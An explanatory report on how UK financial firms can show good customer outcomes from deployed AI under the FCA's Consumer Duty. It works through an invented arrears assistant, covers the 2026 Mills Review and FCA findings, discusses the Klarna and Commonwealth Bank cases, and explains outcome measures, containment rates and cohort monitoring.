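# Proving good customer outcomes from deployed AI under outcomes-based regulation

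## What outcomes-based regulation asks of a firm that uses AI

Outcomes-based regulation sets the result a firm must aim to deliver for its customers and leaves the method largely to the firm. The leading example in finance is the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers. The Duty came into force in July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly private individuals.

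Although the Duty has no chapter on AI, it applies in full when a firm uses an AI system for part of a customer journey. A customer journey is the sequence of steps a customer goes through with a firm, such as joining, getting help, claiming and leaving. The firm must still be able to show that its customers do well, but much of the evidence firms have traditionally kept is about whether staff followed a procedure.

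An invented lender uses an AI system, the arrears assistant, to deal with 100,000 customers a year who have missed a payment. The assistant writes to them, asks about their finances and offers repayment plans. What evidence would show that it leads to good outcomes for them?

### Following a process and serving a customer

Suppose the lender's procedure has five steps. The assistant must write within three days of the missed payment, state the sum owed correctly, ask about income and spending, propose a plan that the customer can afford on those figures, and give the number of a free debt adviser. The assistant completes all five for one customer, a shop worker. The form requires the pay on her last payslip, so she enters £1,500 a month. She spends £1,300 on essentials, which leaves £200, and the assistant sets the plan at £150. But her employer cut her hours the week before, and her next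 payslip will show £1,250, which is £50 less than she spends on essentials. She covers the first instalment with a credit card, misses the second, and ends the year with a default on her record and a new debt, yet an auditor who compares her file with the procedure will find that the assistant followed every step.

The ticks are evidence only of the lender's conduct. To show that the customer had a good outcome, the lender would have to find out later whether she kept to the plan, whether she borrowed to do so, and whether she owed less after a year. It would also need a written definition of a good outcome to check against. The definition has to state a checkable result for the customer at a given stage, such as keeping up an affordable plan for six months without new borrowing.

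The FCA has found the same gap in real firms. In July 2026 it published a review of how firms design products for their customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to products and services consumer duty outcome* (2026) highlights one of the review's criticisms, that some firms described their processes for identifying vulnerable customers but did not demonstrate how they had adapted any product or service to those customers' needs. The FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose health, life events, resilience or capability make harm more likely.

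Process matters as well as results, because a single result, good or bad, is rather weak evidence of how good a service is. Another customer might fill in the same form with the same out-of-date payslip, but pick up overtime and keep her plan. The form would be just as bad for her, but she would be lucky. A regulator who judged firms on single results would therefore punish bad luck. With process rules, a firm also knows in advance what it must do, and a supervisor can check that it does so before anyone comes to harm. But these rules protect customers only from the failures their author foresaw.

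### What the Consumer Duty contains

The Duty has three layers. The top layer is the consumer principle, Principle 12 in the FCA's rulebook, which requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The second layer consists of three cross-cutting rules, which apply to everything a firm does for those customers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises them as requiring a firm to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Good faith here means honest, fair and open dealing, consistent with what customers can reasonably expect.

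The last layer is four outcomes, each with detailed rules. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026), the FCA expects products and services to be fit for purpose and to reach the right people, prices to represent fair value for the benefits, communications to be clear, fair and timely, and customer support to be accessible and effective throughout the product's life. The arrears assistant affects all four. A repayment plan is a service, the fees the assistant adds or waives affect value, its messages are communications, and for most customers in arrears it is the customer support.

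Under PRIN 2A.9, the rulebook's chapter on monitoring, the Duty requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes that customers get from its products, communications and support. The monitoring must be good enough to reveal whether any group of customers fares worse than others. If the firm finds that customers are not getting good outcomes, it must act on the causes. Chapter 11 of FG22/5, the FCA's guidance on the Duty, explains what this involves and leaves the choice of data largely to the firm. Separate rules require the firm's board to review the results at least once a year, and the firm to consider redress where its own acts or omissions have caused foreseeable harm.

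The FCA expects the same standard of outcomes from small firms as from large ones. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that, in its July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring, the FCA nevertheless accepted that smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can demonstrate how they identify and address harm.

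### The standard is a prudent firm, not a perfect result

Principle 12 requires a firm to "act to deliver" good outcomes, but not to guarantee that every customer does well. Under PRIN 2A.7, a rule on interpretation, the standard for the whole Duty is what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity in relation to the same product and takes appropriate account of its customers' needs and characteristics.

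The test is objective, so a lender that did its best still fails if a prudent lender would have done better. But a lender is not responsible for every customer who falls behind, since some customers lose their jobs soon after agreeing to sensible plans. The FCA also accepts that customers can understand and take on the risks of some products, such as losing a home under a mortgage.

On the shop worker's file alone, the lender probably did not breach the Duty, because asking for a recent payslip is a reasonable way to find out what someone earns. But suppose that 6,000 of the lender's 100,000 customers in arrears have had their hours cut since their last payslip, and that most of them break their plans by the second month. A prudent lender would see that in its data and add a question to the form. From then on the harm is foreseeable, and the original form is no longer reasonable. This also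 applies to a lender that never looked at its broken plans, because the test is what a prudent firm would have known.

Monitoring therefore serves two purposes in the legal argument. It provides evidence of how customers fared, and it determines what the firm ought to have foreseen. To prove compliance, a firm has to show both how its customers fared and what it changed once it knew.

The meaning of "prudent" depends on ordinary practice, and there is not yet much ordinary practice for customer-facing AI. Nobody can say with confidence, for example, how often a prudent lender re-tests an arrears assistant. That gives a firm a reason to write down why it chose its checks. The standard still has content, because a lender that ran no checks on broken plans would fail it on any view.

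### Why AI makes the proof harder

Customer-facing AI is already common. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance by an FCA executive director, cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. Customer support was the most common customer-facing use. More than half of respondents were piloting or running agentic AI, which can take actions as well as draft and advise, though most limited it to narrow tasks under human oversight.

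The first difficulty is that such systems, unlike a leaflet, do not stay as they were when approved. A model that passed its tests at launch may perform differently later because products, fraud patterns or customers' behaviour have changed, which engineers call drift. For example, if the arrears assistant estimates normal spending from last year's customers and rents then rise, repayment plans that used to work will start to fail even though no one has changed the software. Suppliers also update their models, and some newer models continue to learn in use, which Mills notes makes them harder to test and audit. He concludes that assurance for higher-risk uses "cannot be a one-off exercise".

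Treating customers individually causes a different problem. When a lender sends everyone the same letter, testing the letter tests what every customer received, but the assistant holds 100,000 different conversations. It may answer two similar questions differently because one customer phrased hers as a complaint, and the lender may then have to explain the difference. Mills says a useful answer is not enough "if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". Individual treatment also makes value harder to judge. If the assistant waives a fee for one customer and not for another, it may be responding to their circumstances or it may have learned who will pay without arguing, and a single file would look the same in either case.

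An AI assistant can also repeat one mistake across a firm's whole customer base. Suppose 50 human advisers used to serve 2,000 customers each. An adviser who misunderstands a rule that matters in 2% of cases will mistreat 40 people in a year, and a colleague may well notice. If the assistant misunderstands the same rule, it will mistreat 2,000 people, and there will be no colleague doing the same work differently who might notice. But scale also has a large advantage for proof, because the assistant leaves a complete record of what it said to every customer, and a pattern is easier to find in 2,000 cases than in 40.

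Finally, the lender probably rents its model from another company, which decides when to change it. Mills is clear that firms remain accountable for outcomes even where a model's behaviour is partly outside their direct control, although errors are harder to trace when several companies' systems are involved. When a widely used model changes, each firm may see too little sign of harm to act, even though the harm across the market is considerable. Customers face a similar problem. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) points out that it is hard to know whether the firm, the model provider, the platform or an agent acting for the customer is responsible.

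Human review, which firms often cite in reply, helps only if the reviewer can actually check the output. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. A reviewer at the lender who sees the shop worker's form and the proposed plan would approve the plan, because everything on the screen is consistent and the missing fact isn't shown.

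### How the FCA applies the Duty to AI

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's position is that it will not introduce new rules for AI and that existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, still apply. The existing rules also include the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for their part of a firm. In the FCA's announcement of the Mills Review, FCA chair Ashley Alder called reliance on the Duty and the regime "critical" to keeping pace with the technology.

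The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* on 6 July 2026. The review draws on responses from firms, consumer groups and technology providers, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, and a comparison of approaches abroad. Mills found the regulatory framework sound overall and asked where it would come under strain, using a five-level scale of autonomy named after the role left to the human. The table sets his assessment of the Duty at each level beside what that level might look like at the lender.

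| Level and human role | The arrears assistant at this level | Assessment of the Consumer Duty by Mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator: uses AI as a tool | Summarises a customer's file for an adviser | Works; established methods can evidence good outcomes |
| 2. Collaborator: works together with the AI | Drafts a plan with the adviser | Works; existing approaches still demonstrate outcomes |
| 3. Consultant: decides after the AI recommends | Recommends a plan, and the adviser chooses | Works, with questions about fair value and suitability |
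| 4. Approver: authorises what the AI prepares | Completes the plan, and the adviser signs it off | Consent, understanding and value become harder to evidence |
| 5. Observer: monitors while the AI acts within limits | Agrees plans itself, and staff watch the results | Pressure point; outcomes may be difficult to evidence |

The scale is useful, but it is hard to apply to an arrears assistant because both the customer and the lender have to be placed on it. A customer who clicks "accept" on a plan is an approver. If no member of staff looks at the plan, the lender is an observer. The only human decision is then made by a customer who is worried about money and sees one option, so that click is not enough to treat the journey as a level 4 case.

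The favourable verdict on level 3 is also open to doubt. An adviser who receives a recommendation is formally free to reject it, but one with 60 to review in a morning will accept nearly all of them, for the reasons Mills himself gives when he discusses overloaded reviewers. Since the formal level shows only who was entitled to decide, a supervisor trying to establish who actually decided would want to know how often advisers depart from the recommendations and whether customers do better when they do.

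The review ends with seven recommendations to the FCA's board. Most concern matters larger than one firm's customers: the boundary of regulation, coordination between authorities, a bigger role for the FCA's AI Lab, foundations for AI agents that deal in financial services, the FCA's own use of AI in supervision, and a public AI service to help people with money. The third bears directly on proof, and recommends that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its frameworks. The FCA would clarify how firms can evidence outcomes in customer journeys that change as they proceed. It would also strengthen its expectations of firms, including monitoring of how systems behave, continued testing in live operation, controls that detect a system outside its expected bounds, and governance that responds to the findings. Actuarial Post carried a similar emphasis on controls in the autumn,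 and Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) summarises the recommendation as a contrast between continuous monitoring and validation at a single point in time.

That is a direction more than a method. Firms had told the review that they needed a clearer interpretation of how to evidence outcomes, and the recommendation passes that request to the FCA. Most of the list is also about the system. The lender could install alarms for drift and out-of-bounds replies, test every week, minute every meeting, and still not know whether the shop worker kept up her plan. Continuous monitoring of a model is a better process than a single test at launch, but the Duty also requires the lender to look at what happened to the customer.

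The review does not itself change the law. Freshfields point out that it is a report to the FCA's board, and that any adaptation of the Duty would need further consultation. They still advise firms to reconsider now whether their methods for consent and outcome testing suit systems that make many small decisions in one customer journey.

The FCA then published *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice, on 19 October 2026. The paper followed a call from Parliament's Treasury Committee for practical guidance. Its examples come from engagement with industry, from supervision and from the AI Lab, including the Lab's live-testing scheme. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins published on LawFuel, identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability,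 and operational resilience. The lawyers expect closer scrutiny of firms' use of AI. They advise firms to compare each use with the FCA's examples and to be ready with evidence that they meet its expectations.

Commenting on the paper in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone stressed the need for controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. A repayment plan fits that description well. *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's concern about dependence on suppliers. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Rundle, 2026), the lawyer complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

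Some of that frustration comes with the approach. Examples of good practice show what satisfied the FCA in another firm's circumstances, and a lender that copied them all would again be following a process rather than showing good outcomes. But firms may face consequences before the expectations are clear. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms, though this is the lawyers' forecast and not an FCA announcement.

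On 24 November the FCA added a page of expectations for agentic AI, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's warning that firms must communicate transparently. A customer in arrears ought to know what she is dealing with, but transparency would not have made the assistant aware of her hours.

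### Comparable regimes

Other countries also combine results and process. Australian law requires licensed firms to provide financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", which is a standard of conduct. Its design and distribution rules come closer to the Duty, because they require a firm to define the customers a product suits, take reasonable steps to reach those customers and review the product when events suggest a poor fit. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's work on AI has concentrated on governance. Its 2024 report *Beware the gap* examined 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms and warned that controls could fall behind adoption. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is more explicit about results. Its fair dealing guidelines set out five outcomes for customers, including suitable products and prompt, effective handling of complaints, and make boards responsible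 for delivering them. The AI risk guidelines it proposed in November 2025 are mostly about process, and cover inventories of AI systems, assessments of how much each one matters, and controls from design to retirement. In both countries, the general rules on treating customers contain the requirements for results, while the AI documents mainly describe how to run the technology. Mills found that international bodies were producing toolkits and sound practices but not yet seeking to set comprehensive standards, and that firms often turned to voluntary technical standards instead.

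## Routine data and the choice of outcome measures

Firms already collect a great deal of data about their customers. Managers and directors receive it as management information (MI), which consists of regular reports on matters such as complaints, reply times and missed payments. The lender has to choose numbers that measure how well customers in arrears do. Most of the numbers it already has were collected to help run a call centre, so if it starts with those, it will probably end up measuring how well the call centre runs. It does better to decide first what result it wants for the customer, and then look for data to measure it.

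### From a promise to a number

The arrears assistant works by text and through the lender's app, and arranges most plans without staff. It passes customers to a human adviser if they ask for one or if it cannot find a plan within the lender's limits.

The lender promises these customers "fair and supportive treatment" in its policy. Nobody could check that promise against a customer's record, so the lender rewrites it as a good outcome: six months after the missed payment, the customer has cleared her arrears or is keeping to an affordable plan, and she has missed no priority bill. Priority bills are those with the worst consequences for non-payment, such as rent, council tax and energy. If the definition left them out, the lender could meet it by collecting its own debt at the expense of the customer's rent. A one-month period would be too short, because the shop worker's plan would still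 have looked sound after she covered the first instalment with a credit card.

Six months is a long wait, however, and a poor final result does not show where the journey went wrong. The lender therefore also writes a definition for each earlier stage and names the harm that it should prevent. An outcome measure records the customer's result directly, while a proxy measure is a substitute that is quicker or cheaper to collect.

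| Stage | Good outcome | Harm to prevent | Outcome measure | Early proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Within two weeks she has paid, agreed a plan or reached a debt adviser | Fees build up while she gets no help | Share of all customers who have done so by day 14 | Share who reply within three days |
| Agreeing a plan | The plan leaves enough for essentials on her current income | She borrows or skips other bills to pay | Share of plans that still leave enough when the lender re-checks income a month later | Share of plans that take more than half of a customer's spare income |
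| Six months on | She has cleared the arrears or is keeping an affordable plan, and has missed no priority bill | Default, or rent arrears in place of loan arrears | Share of all customers with this result | Share up to date after two months |

Naming the harm helps to rule out poor measures. At the stage of agreeing a plan, the harm is a plan the customer cannot afford. The lender could count the share of customers who accept its offer the same day, but this would be a poor measure because worried people also accept plans they cannot afford, as the shop worker did. The proxy in the table would have flagged her case, since her plan took £150 of the £200 she appeared to have.

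The lender also has to decide which customers to count. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 customers reply to the assistant, and 64,000 of them have the good outcome. Of the 20,000 who never reply, only 6,000 have it. Counting only the customers who reply raises the result from 70% to 80% without improving anyone's outcome. Since people who avoid their lender are often the ones in most trouble, the count should include everyone who missed a payment.

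Some of the data lie outside the lender. Its own ledger shows arrears and instalments, but not whether a customer has paid her council tax, which a credit file usually omits too. The lender would have to ask her, or ask for permission to see her bank transactions, and some customers will not answer. If it can establish the result for 90,000 people and 63,000 of them have the good outcome, the rate is 70% among those it could check, but the rate for all 100,000 could be anywhere from 63% to 73%. An honest report would give the range. (To keep the example simple, assume from here on that the lender knows the result for everyone, and that it is 70%.)

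Even a careful definition has gaps. A customer who clears her arrears with a payday loan and pays her rent on time has a good outcome under this definition, although she may well be worse off. The lender could rewrite the definition, but tracking new borrowing alongside it is probably easier.

### Early warnings and thresholds

A proxy is useful only if it is related to the outcome, and the lender can test this on customers whose six months are already over. Suppose 75,000 of them were up to date after two months, and 84% of these later had the good outcome, against 28% of the other 25,000. The proxy is far from perfect, since 12,000 customers were up to date at two months but did badly later. Even so, if the share who are up to date fell from 75% to 71% and nothing else changed, the lender could predict four months early that the rate of good outcomes would fall from 70% to about 68%.

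The relationship may no longer hold when the assistant changes. A new version might set tiny instalments for the first two months and large ones afterwards, and nearly everyone would then be up to date at month two. The lender has to repeat the test after each major update.

The lender also needs a threshold below which it will investigate. The Duty's own standard suggests basing this on what a prudent lender could have achieved. If the threshold were based on past performance, a lender that had always treated people in arrears badly would pass. Suppose that, of the 30,000 customers without the good outcome, 5,000 had lost hours at work since their last payslip, and that one more question on the form would have given 4,000 of them a plan they could keep. A prudent lender could then have reached 74%, so the lender can set its threshold there. The figure of 4,000 is a judgement, and a supervisor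 can dispute it only if the lender has written down its reasoning.

A threshold should also allow for chance. About 8,300 customers enter arrears each month, and chance alone will typically move a 70% rate in a group that size by up to one percentage point either way. In a sample of 400, it can move the rate by four or five points. A three-point fall in the full monthly count therefore needs an explanation, but the same fall in a small survey may be due to chance.

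### What the containment rate leaves out

The most prominent number on the assistant's dashboard is its 85% containment rate, the share of customer contacts it closes without a member of staff. Nobody can work out either this rate or the six-month result from the other. Together, they don't show that the assistant succeeded with 85% of customers and that some of them slipped later.

The containment rate counts contacts, not people, so bad answers can raise it. If 100 customers each contact the lender once and the assistant closes 85 of the chats, the rate is 85%. If 20 of those customers then come back twice more because the first answer didn't help, and the assistant closes those 40 chats too, it has contained 125 of 140 contacts, or 89%.

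The problem would remain if every customer made exactly one contact. The assistant would have handled 85,000 customers alone and passed 15,000 to staff, and 70,000 of the 100,000 would have the good outcome. If all 70,000 dealt only with the assistant, it succeeded with 82% of its customers and the staff succeeded with none of theirs. If all 15,000 who reached staff did well, the assistant succeeded with only 65%. Both possibilities match the dashboard and the six-month check exactly. The lender could find out which is closer to the truth by linking the two sets of records, but the comparison would still be unfair because the assistant passes on the cases that are hardest for it.

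Software also needs a rule for when a contact is closed. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a widely used tool for building such assistants, counts a session as resolved if it reaches its closing stage and the user either confirms that the problem is solved or lets the session time out. A customer who got her answer and left is therefore counted the same as one who gave up. The dashboard in Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* separates "resolved confirmed" from "resolved implied", but a firm that reports only the total omits this distinction.

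CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* recommends counting how many contained customers call again about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. That would expose the useless answers in the example of the 100 chats, but it would miss the shop worker's problem, because she had no reason to call back until her plan failed weeks later.

The containment rate is still a useful measure of how much work the assistant takes off the staff, which a lender needs to know to plan its budget. But a customer in arrears may need to move from the assistant to a trained adviser, and a manager with a containment target has a reason to make the adviser harder to find. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

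### What the FCA found in July 2026

Real firms make similar mistakes. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) is based on board reports, firms' answers to information requests, and a survey of 56 firms about their monitoring frameworks, data and testing, and governance. These sources are good evidence of how firms monitor outcomes, or at least of how they describe it, but weaker evidence that better monitoring leads to better outcomes. The review does not compare the customers of firms with strong and weak monitoring, and it refers to "some firms" and "many firms" without giving numbers.

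The stronger firms first considered what could go well or badly for customers, then chose data to measure it. One wrote a separate definition of a good outcome for each of its key products, covering stages such as joining, using the service and leaving. Others identified a product's main risks of harm and turned each into something they could check. One firm based its targets on past performance, but it challenged any that might be too easy, reviewed them all at least once a year and set some above its historic results. A smaller firm combined past performance with outside benchmarks and the judgement of senior managers.

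Some of the best examples used data that firms already had. One firm looked at the applicants it had rejected, found that certain sales channels were sending it many people without enough income or savings, and ended two paid affiliate relationships. Another, which sold high-risk products, compared customers' net deposits with their declared income and individually reviewed everyone above a threshold. It closed the accounts of customers who had borrowed to fund their trading. Comparing deposits with income measures the harm much more directly than a satisfaction score would.

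One firm discovered that it was putting some customers' tax payments in the wrong category and missing some of their gambling transactions. It corrected the rules and recorded a 12.8% increase in accuracy. If the arrears assistant used bank transactions to estimate what customers spend on essentials, similar mistakes would lead it to set the wrong plan, and a later check that used the same categories would find the plan affordable.

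Weaker firms often had plenty of data but no definition of a good outcome to compare it with. Some used activity measures, such as conversion rates or the completion of reviews, in place of outcomes, although a customer can complete a review and still end up with the wrong product. Others could not show how results differed between groups of customers. Many firms did not clearly explain their thresholds. One had set thresholds for complaints, file-review pass rates, client retention and engagement with mortgage reviews, but could not consistently explain the basis for them. The FCA also criticised reliance on lagging indicators, which change only after customers have been harmed.

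The findings on remedies are perhaps the most useful for a firm about to adjust an AI system. One firm found that its live chat was unclear, verification was slow and customers had to keep coming back. It agreed on clearer messages, better handovers and staff training. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between agents and did not always resolve complex issues first time. The FCA gave more weight to firms that tested whether a change had reduced repeat contact and unresolved cases than to those that could only show they had agreed to act. For the lender, evidence that a new question about working hours had worked would be a fall in broken plans among people whose hours have changed.

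Even the FCA's examples of good practice sometimes omit the customer outcome. One firm's customers complained of delays when they had to post identity documents to withdraw their money. The firm introduced a new electronic check and reported that pass rates improved by 5% for anti-money-laundering checks and 20% for bank verification. Both improvements probably helped, but the review does not report how long customers then waited for their money.

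### A reply in two minutes

The review also mentions a pilot of AI comprehension testing, but its closest example to the arrears assistant is a chatbot. A firm learned that its customers wanted to raise queries directly without making a formal complaint. It added a chat to its app so that they could speak to someone, then used AI to route them to the right team. The chatbot also sends customers for priority handling if they use keywords that may indicate vulnerability. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under 2 minutes, and the average resolution time from 4 days to under 3 hours.

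The gain in speed is almost certainly real. If the hard questions still took as long as ever, the average could have fallen from 4 days to 3 hours only if the chat had attracted about 31 new, easy queries, each resolved instantly, for every old one. Speed matters to customers, especially to someone trying to stop a payment that leaves her account tomorrow.

The AI's contribution is far less clear, because the staffed chat came before the AI routing and the FCA gives a single pair of before-and-after figures for both changes. The FCA also does not define "first response", so an automatic greeting might count. The averages could also hide long waits for some customers. If 95% of queries take ten minutes and 5% take two days, the average is still under three hours, and the slow 5% are likely to include the most complicated problems.

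The data do not show whether the answers were right or what happened to the customers next. The shop worker would default on her unaffordable plan whether the lender sent it in two minutes or in 22 hours. There is also no figure for how many cases the keyword search missed, although the firm could estimate one by having staff read a sample of the chats that it did not flag. The search can easily find the word "bereavement", but it might miss a customer who writes that her husband always used to deal with this.

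In *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, Stevens (2026) responded to the review for the charity Money and Mental Health. Its mystery shoppers had found that some banks identify signs of vulnerability and route customers to the right team more quickly. She calls such improvements only a first step, and wants firms to check that they work for customers across the whole journey.

### Klarna's AI assistant

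Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, put an AI assistant into customer service in early 2024. *Klarna*, published by OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reports the first month's results. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

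In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had lowered quality. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a human, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview. Klarna began recruiting remote agents, though only two were working at the time. The change was partial, as Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was otherwise keeping its policy of not replacing employees who left. Customer Experience Dive, citing the company's results, reported that by November Klarna's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

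Klarna still maintained that satisfaction had not dropped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts can be true, because the assistant mostly receives simple questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones, and now handle equal numbers of each. Their overall score is 80%. If the assistant handles only simple questions and also scores 80%, it is "on par" with the human agents overall, even though its score on simple questions is ten percentage points lower than theirs.

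The fall in repeat inquiries is the closest of the first-month figures to an outcome measure. It is some evidence that the assistant solved people's problems, but repeat inquiries also fall when people give up. None of the published figures measures whether customers received the refunds they were owed or avoided late fees. Siemiatkowski also gave no measurement of the lower quality he described, and the company, which was preparing to go public, had reasons to reassure customers about its brand. The case shows that a firm can publish good figures for speed, cost and satisfaction and its chief executive can still conclude that quality has suffered, but it does not prove that the assistant harmed anyone.

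### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, began using an AI voice bot in June 2025 to find out why customers were calling and direct them to the right specialist. In iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, a spokesperson said the technology was making help easier and faster to get. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

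The staff's union disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* states that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision, apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose whether to stay. It told iTnews that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had conceded the rise in calls.

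The union was a party to the dispute, and the bank's public admission was about staffing, not the bot's performance. But the claim of 2,000 fewer calls and the rise in calls could both be true, because the bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week from a total that was growing for other reasons. Microsoft, which helped the bank build its customer service platform, puts the contact centre's load at 50,000 calls a day. If the load was similar in mid-2025, 2,000 calls a week was less than 1% of the total, and a slight increase in demand would have cancelled out the reduction. To know how many calls the bot had saved, the bank needed to estimate how many it would have received without the bot. It also needed a different measure, such as how many customers had their problem solved, to know whether customers were better off.

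The bank has since extended its use of AI. According to Microsoft, the messaging channel "resolved end-to-end" about 84.6% of self-service chats in May 2026, almost the same as the arrears assistant's containment rate. The article does not explain how the bank decides that a chat is resolved, and it gives no figure for how customers fared afterwards.

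## Following groups of customers over time

A monthly dashboard counts what happened to all customers in a given month. June's figure for broken repayment plans, for example, combines customers who first missed a payment in January with others who first missed one in May. If the number of people in arrears doubles in May, the share of plans that break in June may well fall, because many of the plans are too new to have failed.

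Cohort monitoring avoids this problem. A cohort is a group of customers who share a trait or a starting date. The firm follows each cohort over time, so it can compare people at the same stage of the same journey.

### How cohort monitoring works

The lender decides who is in the group before it has any results. The March cohort might be everyone who missed a payment between 1 and 31 March, about 8,300 people. Recording this definition prevents anyone from deciding in September to exclude customers who ignored the assistant's messages.

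The lender then follows all 8,300 customers, including those who leave. Suppose 1,000 have left by September, some because they refinanced elsewhere and others because the lender sold their debts to a collection firm. Of the 7,300 who remain, 5,700 (78%) have the good outcome. Only 110 of those who left have it, so the rate for the whole cohort is 70%. Customers whose debts the lender sold because they had stopped paying have probably had some of the worst outcomes, and they are also the easiest to lose from the data.

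The lender checks each cohort at the same intervals after the missed payment, such as two weeks, two months and six months. It compares March's customers at two months with February's at two months.

Finally, it records which version of the assistant each customer dealt with at each stage, and the date of every change to the model, its instructions or the affordability rules. Similarly, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers that use algorithms fed with external consumer data to keep a version-controlled inventory of those algorithms, explain any material change, and describe how they monitor performance, including drift.

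These dates help the lender work out what went wrong. Suppose version 2 of the assistant goes live on 1 April. If it sets worse plans, the January to March cohorts will look normal and poor outcomes will start with the April cohort. But if it sets good plans and gives worse answers to people who later ask to change an instalment, the January cohort will look normal at two months and poor at six, because its customers started using the new version between those checks.

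The dates can't prove that the new version was to blame. Council tax bills also go up on 1 April, which would hurt customers on existing plans in much the same way. To separate the two causes, the lender would need some customers who stayed on the old version over the same months, ideally chosen at random.

A slow decline is harder to detect than a sudden fall. With two cohorts of 8,300 and results near 70%, chance can produce a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. If the true rate falls by half a point a month, each monthly change will be hard to distinguish from chance, but after eight months the rate will be four points lower. The lender should therefore also compare every new cohort with a fixed baseline, such as the last cohort before the assistant's launch.

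### When the worse service has the better average

Customers in a cohort are at the same stage but may still differ in other ways. To compare the assistant with staff, the lender takes 10,000 customers whom the assistant handled alone and 10,000 whom staff served. It calls a case simple if the customer has one debt and a steady wage, and complex otherwise.

| Good outcome at six months | Simple cases | Complex cases | All cases |
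|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6,000 of 7,500 (80%) | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) |
| Staff | 2,550 of 3,000 (85%) | 3,850 of 7,000 (55%) | 6,400 of 10,000 (64%) |

The assistant leads by six points overall, yet staff do better with simple cases and much better with complex ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens because three-quarters of the assistant's cases are simple, while 70% of the staff's cases are complex. A board that saw only the last column might move more customers to the assistant and make their outcomes worse.

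Comparing both services on the same mix of cases corrects for this. If staff had served the assistant's 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex cases at their own success rates, 7,750 customers would have had the good outcome, 750 more than with the assistant. This assumes that complex cases are equally hard whichever service handles them. The staff's true advantage is larger than it appears in the table if the assistant passes on the worst of the complex cases, and smaller if the customers who reach staff are the persistent ones, who would have sorted out their debts anyway.

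The comparison can also mislead if the assistant labels cases as simple or complex at the end of the chat. Suppose it labels 500 simple cases that went badly as complex. Its record on simple cases becomes 6,000 of 7,000, or 86%, and it now appears to beat the staff. The lender can prevent this by sorting customers on facts it held before the first message.

The same arithmetic can make an improving service appear to be drifting. If the assistant raised its success rate to 82% for simple cases and 43% for complex ones, but a recession pushed the share of complex cases from 25% to 40%, its overall success rate would fall from 70% to 66%.

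### Small groups

Chance has more effect on results when a cohort is split into smaller groups. Suppose 400 customers have told the lender they have hearing loss, and 62% of them have the good outcome, against 70% of all customers. The usual margin of error is about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of customers. For p = 0.62 and n = 400, this gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 67%. The whole interval is below 70%, so the lender has good evidence that these customers fare worse.

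If there were only 50 of them, the interval would be about 48% to 76%. The service might be failing half of them, or they might be doing better than average. A report of "no significant difference" would be correct, but a director could easily take it to mean no difference.

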